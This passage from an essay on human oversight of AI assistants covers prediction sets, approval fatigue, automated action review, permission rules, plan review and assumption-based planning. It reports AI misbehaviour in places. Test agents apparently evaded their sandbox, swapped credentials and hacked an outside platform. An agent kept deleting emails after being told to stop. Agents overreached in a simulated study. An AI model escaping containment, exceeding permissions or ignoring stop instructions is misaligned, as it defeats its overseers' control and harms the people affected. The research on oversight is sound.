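It is also unclear how people should use a prediction set. The doctor who sees "eczema or psoriasis" cannot tell that the model gave eczema a much higher probability. With reliable probabilities, she could weigh the likelihood of each mistake against the harm it would do, but with only a list, she does not know how much weight to give each option. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use of a prediction set as underdefined for this reason, and sets out several strategies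 for using one. Adding the probabilities would give the doctor more information, though it might also lead her to favor the top answer again.

### When the list leaves out the right answer

Suppose the patient has ringworm, which the model gave a probability of only 0.12. A doctor who must choose between eczema and psoriasis will get it wrong, even if she would have recognised ringworm without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person who was right on their own would have been wrong with the system.

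The average in the earlier calculation hides this harm. Out of 100 patients, the set contains the right diagnosis for 90, and the doctor gets 81 of them right. If her unaided accuracy is 70% for every kind of patient, she would have got 63 of those 90 right on her own, along with 7 of the 10 whose diagnosis the set leaves out. With the system, she diagnoses 18 more of the 90 correctly but fails 7 patients she would have diagnosed correctly without it. She may fail fewer than 7 in practice, because people and models often find the same cases hard, as they did in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues.

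The clinic can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system by collecting diagnoses that doctors made unaided and counting how often the doctor was right but the system's list would have left out the correct diagnosis. This count captures the full harm only if a doctor who picks the correct diagnosis from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. If the clinic assumes only that such shorter lists help on average, it can estimate only a range for the harm, and Straitouri and colleagues found that this range is often wide.

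They also worked out how to choose a threshold that keeps the average harm below a limit. Their formula adds a margin of 1/(*n* + 1) for a sample of *n* cases, so a clinic that wants to keep harm below 1% needs at least 99 cases, even if it finds no harm in them. When they applied the method to the distorted photographs, every setting short of the full list caused some harm with all five image classifiers they tried. The most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit, so a designer who accepted that limit would have to give up some accuracy.

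The method treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, but leaving out a rare cancer is much worse than confusing two mild rashes. A clinic might therefore prefer the lenient version, even though it was less accurate with photographs of chairs and bears. The participants in that study were members of the public, and a dermatologist may be better at noticing when the right diagnosis is missing from the list. Straitouri and colleagues mention a Google tool that uses prediction sets for skin conditions, and cite a study in which it improved the diagnoses of physicians and nurses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is encouraging evidence for lists in medicine, but it does not show whether doctors should be allowed to choose a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

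AI agents rarely choose their options from a fixed list. If the office agent asks whether to archive or delete the inactive accounts, no calculation guarantees that one of the two is right. For that guarantee, the company would need a record of similar requests with the right option marked for each. Without such a record, the agent's options are only suggestions, so an "Other" button is more important than it is with a prediction set.

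### Asking people to decide first

Another way to weaken a recommendation's influence is to delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) using cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think before they respond. In their experiment, 199 people made decisions about food with AI suggestions. One design required participants to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their choice. Another showed the suggestion only if they asked for it, and a third made them wait for it.

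These designs reduced overreliance, in that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the system showed its recommendation with an explanation. Explanations are the more common remedy, but a person inclined to agree can skim one and still agree. It is harder to skip making a decision when the system requires one before it shows its recommendation.

People who enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this trait need for cognition) benefited more from the designs on average. The designs may therefore help least with people who are most inclined to rely on the AI instead of thinking for themselves.

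Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people overseeing agents record their own view first. This also gives the organisation a record of what they thought before the agent influenced them. With records like those in Kahn and colleagues' military experiment, a clinic could learn over many cases which doctors change their minds too readily and which never do.

Deciding first can cause anchoring too, since people may cling to their initial answer. It also requires enough knowledge to form a view. The office employee can say which customers ought to lose their accounts, but probably cannot write a database command to compare with the agent's. The employee should therefore commit to an expected outcome, such as the number of accounts the clean-up will affect. If they expect about two hundred and the agent proposes several thousand, they have a reason to stop.

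### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller goes further and would drop the recommendation altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that recommendations take control away from the decision-maker, and that adding an explanation doesn't give it back. He also argues that they don't fit how people make decisions, because people consider several possibilities and look for evidence that separates them. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the person considers a possible answer, the system shows the evidence for and against it, and the person decides.

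In the clinic, the doctor might first ask about psoriasis. The system could show her that the thick, silvery scale supports psoriasis, while the rash's position in the crease of the elbow counts against it. She could then ask about eczema, or about ringworm, which the prediction set left out. This system would rank near the bottom of the ten-level scale because it does not choose for her, although it does much of the analysis. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out in 2000 that a system can automate the analysis of information and the choice of action to different degrees.

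Miller's proposal addresses the problem of one-sided explanations. A system that recommends eczema and explains why gives the doctor only the case for eczema, so she has to build the case against it herself. But his paper is a position paper, with no experiment testing whether people decide better this way. A model may also produce convincing evidence that is false or irrelevant, and a person with no recommendation to follow may just pick the answer with more points in its favour. The approach also takes time, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a cockpit emergency.

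### Effort, dislike and framing

All of these designs require more of the user than a single recommendation does. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed. They made people faster at classifying names, but on the emotion task the people without help were fastest. A short list saves time by ruling out answers, but people also need time to read it and compare it with their own view.

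Longer lists could cause choice overload, in which people choose badly or not at all because they have too many options. In the best-known study, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers either 6 or 24 jams to taste. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies, so choice overload seems to occur in some settings but not all. Shoppers choose jam by taste, whereas a diagnosis is right or wrong, so a more relevant result comes from Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, whose participants became less accurate as sets grew longer, unless the photographs were easy.

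A menu of two or three options is unlikely to overload anyone, but forty in a day might. The employee would then start to pick the first option without reading the others, just as people approve permission requests without reading them. Organisations should therefore offer menus only for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the alternatives really differ. An agent should ask whether to archive or delete accounts, for example, but not what to name the backup file.

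Users may also dislike the designs that help them. In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably remove those designs. Mitchell and colleagues see this as part of a wider problem, and cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. They conclude that user approval is a poor measure of how well people are overseeing a system. Users' dislike still matters, because people who find a safeguard irritating may rush through it or switch to a product without it. A hospital can require its doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the maker of a consumer app cannot count on users to accept a similar step.

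Finally, whoever writes the list still shapes the decision. The prediction sets and the wildfire game offered people only options that an AI had ranked highly, so a model's weaknesses can affect its lists. Cresswell and colleagues found that people using prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects the model was bad at recognising, such as batteries and blankets. An "Other" button lets people choose something outside the list, but it does not help them notice when the list is bad.

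Framing is harder to detect when every option rests on the same mistake. If the office agent offers to archive the inactive accounts, delete them or email their owners first, all three options depend on the agent's definition of "inactive". Asking the employee to decide before seeing the options could help. Someone who has already written "close the accounts that nobody is paying for" is more likely to notice that none of the options mentions payment.

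## How much should users have to approve?

Users also have to decide how much an AI agent may do without asking. In the office, the employee could approve every database command, give the agent lasting permission for certain actions, read its plan before it starts, or let it work and interrupt if something looks wrong.

| Arrangement | What the user sees | When | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
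| Approving each action | One command or file change | Before every action | A harmful command among dozens of harmless ones |
| Standing permissions | A list of tools or kinds of action to allow, ask about or block | Once, before the work starts | A harmful use of a tool that is usually harmless |
| Plan review | The steps the agent intends to take | Once per task, before anything changes | An assumption missing from the plan, or an action that departs from it |
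| Free running with a right to interrupt | A log of the agent's work, if the user looks | While the agent works | Anything that finishes before the user notices |

### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each command or file change by default. Asking every time means nothing happens without consent, but it also produces the most requests, and so the most approval fatigue. Nearly every request is routine, so people who read the first twenty carefully find that it made no difference and read the next twenty less carefully.

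Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported.

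Requests can also be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran without a prompt because users had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

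Even a clear command is sometimes not enough to judge an action by. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. For example, the deletion command does not mention the paying subscribers.

### Anthropic's trial of August 2026

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Finding out whether users check the commands requires showing them a harmful one.

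Anthropic tested whether users would approve a dangerous command in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

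Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue during the session cannot be the whole explanation. Some testers may have had a habit of clicking through prompts from their normal work, not understood the command, or cared little about a project that was not theirs.

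Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. The agent can read files, and edit files within the project, without review. If the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

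Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total only to 943. Automated checks still let some harmful actions through, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

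Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The 89% doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

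Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

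In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

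An independent experiment suggests that people can review better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 people recruited from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

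In a second group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest, so having fewer requests did not visibly help in such a short session.

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they answered at most 18 requests, written in plain language with details such as the amount or the recipient. Overreach was also far more common in Yan's study, at seven of 18 actions, and participants could reasonably have wanted some of it, such as $12 travel insurance. The two refusal rates are therefore not directly comparable.

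The number of approval requests matters more in longer sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and uses modelling, without human participants, to show that asking more often can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, with a harmful one near the end. If it asks about every action, the user has about a 5% chance of refusing the harmful one. If a filter passes on only the ten actions it rates riskiest, the user is still fresh and might refuse the harmful one 17% of the time. Even if the filter misses the harmful action one time in ten, the user's chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is three times the chance with constant requests, but the action would still go ahead about 85% of the time.

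### Standing permissions

Users can avoid repeated approval requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In some of Anthropic's products, they can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of letting Claude read a calendar freely but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. In the office, the employee could let the agent read the customer table, require approval for changes and block deletion.

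Users write approval rules before they know which cases the rules will cover. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules because they would let harmful commands bypass its check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue but also silently widen what the user trusts. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and send email could send the list to a stranger.

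Yan tested standing permissions with a third group. Before the simulated day began, its 35 members chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They blocked 97 of 245 cases of overreach, or 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, this was about 20 percentage points lower than the rate in the group asked to approve every action.

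This was mainly because they had decided very little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked them about overreach, they approved it two times out of three. Only 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under an "allow" rule, compared with 133 that people approved during the day. In the private information category, a "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 chose it.

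It is unclear why this group approved more of the requests it saw. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

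Yan concludes that the middle option, "ask", is less cautious than it looks, because it leaves the decision until later, when the user is busier. "Never" gives firmer protection, but it also blocks wanted actions when a category mixes them with unwanted ones. For example, the office could not block all deletion if customers have a right to have their data erased. A narrower rule, such as blocking deletion of more than ten accounts at a time, would prevent the disastrous clean-up and still allow individual requests.

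### Reviewing the plan

In plan review, the user reads, edits and approves an agent's whole plan before it acts. Claude Code offers this as Plan Mode, and users can still step in while the agent carries out the plan. Anthropic says Plan Mode shifts people's attention from individual steps to the overall strategy, where they tend to most want to exercise judgement.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people read plans more critically, perhaps because a plan is written in ordinary language and there is only one to review. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch a dangerous mistake.

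*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of involving people in an AI agent's planning and execution. The study had 248 participants, a simulated assistant and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time. Involvement helped people fix flawed plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results.

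But it did not help people learn when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that wrong plans misled people because they sounded plausible. Taking part also required considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users' involvement made the plan worse. Plan review therefore seems most useful when the plan is likely to need correction and the user knows enough to correct it.

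A plan, like Claude Code's to-do checklist, can also leave out the most important fact. For the customer accounts, either one helps only if it states which definition of "inactive" the agent is using.

Some users also treat the plan as a record of what the agent did. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they oversee coding agents. Several judged the finished work partly by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said he looks at the plan and the end result, and "I don't care what it does in between". Users who review work this way can miss it when an agent departs from its plan halfway through.

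One remedy is to add checkpoints during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. For the customer accounts, the natural checkpoint comes after the agent draws up its list and before it changes anything. The employee can then check a few accounts, which may reveal the mistake faster than reading the plan again.

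### Letting the agent run

Many experienced users let the agent work and rely on being able to interrupt it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides evidence on how they do this, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic analysed whole sessions in Claude Code. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models, but could not link these into sessions.

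Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

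Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect who stayed rather than users changing their strategy.

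More interruptions also do not mean that people are catching most mistakes, because nobody knows how many they miss. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns (32% of 9%).

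The agent also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sorted its reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
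| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

Offering a choice was about three times as common as asking for approval. A choice gives the user something to decide, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude itself classified the stops, and privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the conversations.

The right to interrupt is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, people could keep watching closely for only half an hour.

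Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched at all. The 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, described four kinds of oversight:

- They set limits and gave standing instructions before the work started.
- They planned the task together with the agent.
- Occasionally, they monitored the agent while it worked.
- They reviewed the results afterwards, which was the kind they discussed most.

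The developers usually gave agents small tasks, so there was little time to watch them work and not much to miss. When the developers spotted a mistake partway through, correcting the agent did not always work, and one developer preferred to stop it and start again. Reviewing the work afterwards was also difficult because they had to understand a lot of code they had not written. They often relied on test results or a quick look instead of reading all of it.

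In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Both findings can be true, since people who don't watch continuously can still step in when they happen to notice a problem.

Users who notice a problem may still be unable to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A permission setting can block an action even when the model doesn't follow instructions in the chat. The office employee may have no chance to intervene, because a single database command can delete several thousand accounts in a moment.

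### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

People should focus on questions they can answer better than the agent or the automated check. These are mainly questions about what they want, such as whether archiving the accounts would be enough, rather than whether a line of database code is correct. That is a good reason to ask a person about the choice of approach and the plan, and to let routine reading and editing go ahead without approval.

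A person should also decide on actions that are hard to undo, spend money, expose private information or affect people outside the team. Practitioners are already more cautious about many of these. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. About three quarters said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

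Approval requests could be rare if agents asked only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would ask about one or two. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are usually easy to restore. An agent that emails customers would take irreversible actions constantly, so its user would need a different rule, perhaps approving a template and the list of recipients.

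The request also has to describe the consequences. "Permanently delete 3,412 accounts, 260 of which made a payment last month" would probably stop the employee, while the database command would not. But someone has to think to include payments, and a designer who had thought of them might have corrected the definition of inactive already. Showing the number of accounts and a few examples is an easier safeguard and can reveal mistakes nobody predicted.

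Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise an employee who refuses one deletion command may soon be asked to approve a different command that does the same thing. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a tired user who approves ten requests has not necessarily agreed to the eleventh.

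If an agent asks for approval less often, such as twice a week, the user may not know enough about its work to answer well. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who must suddenly take over. Explaining what has happened so far in each request can help, but a user in a hurry may not read the explanation.

### Why defaults decide much of the outcome

Most of these arrangements are available in the same product, so which one people use depends heavily on the default. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a lot of time configuring their agents, but others used the default controls. One said, "I have not messed around with the configurations too much". Office employees are even less likely than these experienced professionals to look for a settings page.

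The change to Claude Code shows how much a default setting affects what users have to approve. When Anthropic collected the data for its February study, users had to approve each action by default. Since 14 August, new users on the affected plans have had an automated check by default instead. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on those plans, which extends the change to people who don't write code. Anyone who had deliberately chosen another setting could keep it.

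Based on Anthropic's figures, this should protect the typical user better than a series of prompts did. But it could be worse for a careful reviewer who doesn't notice the change and assumes the agent will still ask for approval. A company that changes a default should therefore tell its users which actions will now go ahead without their approval.

Administrators can make this decision for staff by setting the organisation's default mode. In the customer accounts example, an administrator could let the agent read freely, require plan review for bulk changes and block permanent deletion. If the administrator leaves deletion on "ask", an employee who has already approved many requests that day may be more likely to approve deleting paying subscribers by mistake.

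## Which assumptions should be made explicit, and how?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong thing. If the office allows its agent to delete accounts, the agent could delete those of paying subscribers because it uses a definition of "inactive" that nobody has seen. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, points out that people now describe the output they want instead of giving a computer precise commands, so AI tools have to make assumptions about people's goals.

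Even a small request involves too many assumptions to write down. Sorting them by subject helps, because the subject determines who can check each one.

### Four kinds of assumption

Some assumptions concern what the user wants. The agent takes "inactive" to mean twelve months without a login, and "remove" to mean permanent deletion. Users also have preferences about methods, which they rarely mention. The employee assumes that the agent will not switch off the backups to finish sooner. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes the point that an AI trained to pursue a goal does not automatically inherit human judgement about which methods are acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, uses the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention.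 Only the user can confirm or correct these assumptions, so the agent has to state them where the user will see them.

Other assumptions are about facts. The agent relies on the last-login date in the customer table. If the company's phone app never updates that date, customers who use the app every day look inactive. The agent or an engineer could check this by comparing the table with the app's records, but the employee's opinion would be of little use.

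OpenAI relied on an assumption about the world when it tested agents in a sandbox. It assumed that this test environment was closed off from outside systems. According to Axios, the agents found they could leave messages for future agents inside OpenAI's systems, and used them to swap login credentials and ways of exploiting weaknesses. The researchers did not know about this message board, and deleted it by accident while fixing a server outage. The agents set up a replacement within two days, and eventually got out of the sandbox and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

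A company also assumes that the system works well on the intended job. The developer may have tested it on small, tidy databases, while the company has a fifteen-year-old one with two columns called "status". Neither can check this assumption alone, because the developer knows the test conditions and the company knows its database.

The remaining kind of assumption is about what people will notice or do. The company assumes that the employee will spot a list that is far too long, and that customers will read a warning email and log in to save their accounts. A designer has to check such assumptions by watching what people do, because asking them is a poor way to find out. Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial approved a clearly dangerous command, and participants in Yan's experiment felt in control regardless of how much overreach they stopped.

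### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a design depends on people reacting in a certain way. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

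Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer assesses how dangerous each possible malfunction would be. An unwanted activation of MCAS was manageable if the pilots recognised and countered it at once, but it could destroy the aircraft if they were slow. Boeing assumed the pilots would respond promptly and correctly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigations, devoted a 2019 report to this problem, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard assessments. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation that the crews had faced multiple alarms and alerts at the same time. Boeing had run simulator tests with unwanted nose-down movements, but it had not simulated the sensor failure behind them.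 The test pilots therefore faced an easier emergency than the airline crews did, without the other warnings that the same failure sets off.

There had also been a warning in 2012, when one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Both the assumption and evidence against it were therefore on paper. Writing an assumption down helps only if somebody has the job of testing it and the authority to change the design if the assumption proves wrong.

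The NTSB recommended better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, as well as designs, procedures and training that limit the damage when pilots don't act as the manufacturer assumed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Congress turned part of this into law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code, assumptions about how quickly pilots respond must now be realistic, rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. Before approving another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, the American aviation regulator required updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

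No similar rule covers the office agent, but the company could follow the same principle. If the agent's safety depends on the employee refusing a bad deletion, the company can send the employee a harmless fake deletion request and check whether they refuse it. The fake should arrive on a busy afternoon among the usual requests, because a test in a quiet room with a single request would repeat the weakness of Boeing's simulator tests.

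### Assumption-based planning

Most teams make far more assumptions than they can test. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for choosing among them while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and look for the places in it where surprises are most likely.

They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. They deliberately leave out whether the assertion is true, because people often mistake judgements for facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but it rests on indirect measurement. The method then has five steps:

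1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Ask which of these could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
4. Plan shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

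Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The book replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which better conveys that the plan rests on the assumption.

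An assumption can be very important to an organisation without being load-bearing in this sense. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had put a lot of money and energy into preparing for this, but its plan would have been the same if it had fought alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

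The implicit assumptions proved more valuable to find. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they give as examples, arguably only the implicit ones counted as important. This is one document, and the researchers made the judgement themselves, but the result makes sense because planners tend to write down what they have already thought about.

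To find the others, Dewar and colleagues look for choices in a plan and ask what would have to be true for each choice to be right. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more than a promise to train the best possible soldiers, because no army would choose the opposite of that promise. The office agent has chosen to delete accounts that nobody has logged in to for twelve months. That choice is right only if everyone who values an account logs in, and a person who sees the condition stated this way may well think of the subscribers.

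Dewar also suggests showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The note invites a newcomer to add something that seemed too obvious to mention. A colleague from billing, for example, might quickly spot a missing assumption about the customer accounts. He also warns that an organisation whose plan has worked for years forgets what the plan depended on. The office's definition of "inactive" may have been sound until the company introduced subscriptions that renew automatically.

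Applied to the clean-up, the method could produce a table like this one, with an assumption of each kind.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inactive" means twelve months without a login | The list contains accounts with recent payments | Confirm the definition with the employee | Archive accounts instead of deleting them |
| The last-login date is accurate | The app's records show later activity | Correct the dates from the app's records | Keep a copy of the customer table |
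| The agent can handle this database | It makes mistakes on a sample of 50 accounts | Give it a description of every column | Limit each run to 100 accounts |
| The employee will notice a bad list | The employee approves a planted bad list | Show totals and example accounts | Have a colleague check the archive before it expires |

The hedging column is useful even if the team has focused on the wrong assumptions, since a hedge such as an archive protects against many kinds of mistakes. Hedging is the part of the method closest to failure analysis, which starts from the ways a plan could fail rather than from the beliefs behind it.

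Evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises is thin. Dewar says the number of prevented surprises is difficult to measure directly, and offers examples from his own practice instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed a booming economy would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, which began before the company had finished doing so. The 1993 report proposes judging the method by whether planners find it useful. But people can find a method useful without planning any better, and nobody in these accounts compared teams that used it with teams that did not.

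The method also takes days or weeks of interviews and reading, while an office agent finishes its work in minutes. A company could reasonably use the method once to cover all bulk changes to customer data, but not repeat it for every request.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers disclose where a system works well mainly through model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the model's intended uses and users, and the uses its developers consider out of scope. It also breaks down test results by relevant conditions and groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. For example, a card for face recognition software would report accuracy separately for different skin types and lighting conditions.

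System cards cover a whole product, including its safeguards and safety test results. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish them with major models, and the cards can be more than a hundred pages long.

The most useful part of a card for the office is its conditions of use. Suppose the developer has tested its agent on databases with up to 50 tables and has never tested unsupervised deletion. An administrator who reads this can block deletion, or at least try the agent on a copy of the database first. The employee who clicks "approve" will probably never open the card, so the condition protects customers only if someone enforces it through a setting.

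A card also covers the other kinds of assumption poorly. Its writers do not know what this employee means by "inactive" or whether this company's login dates are accurate. They can report how often testers caught the system's mistakes, but the testers may have been more attentive or less tired than the office's staff.

### Plans that list assumptions

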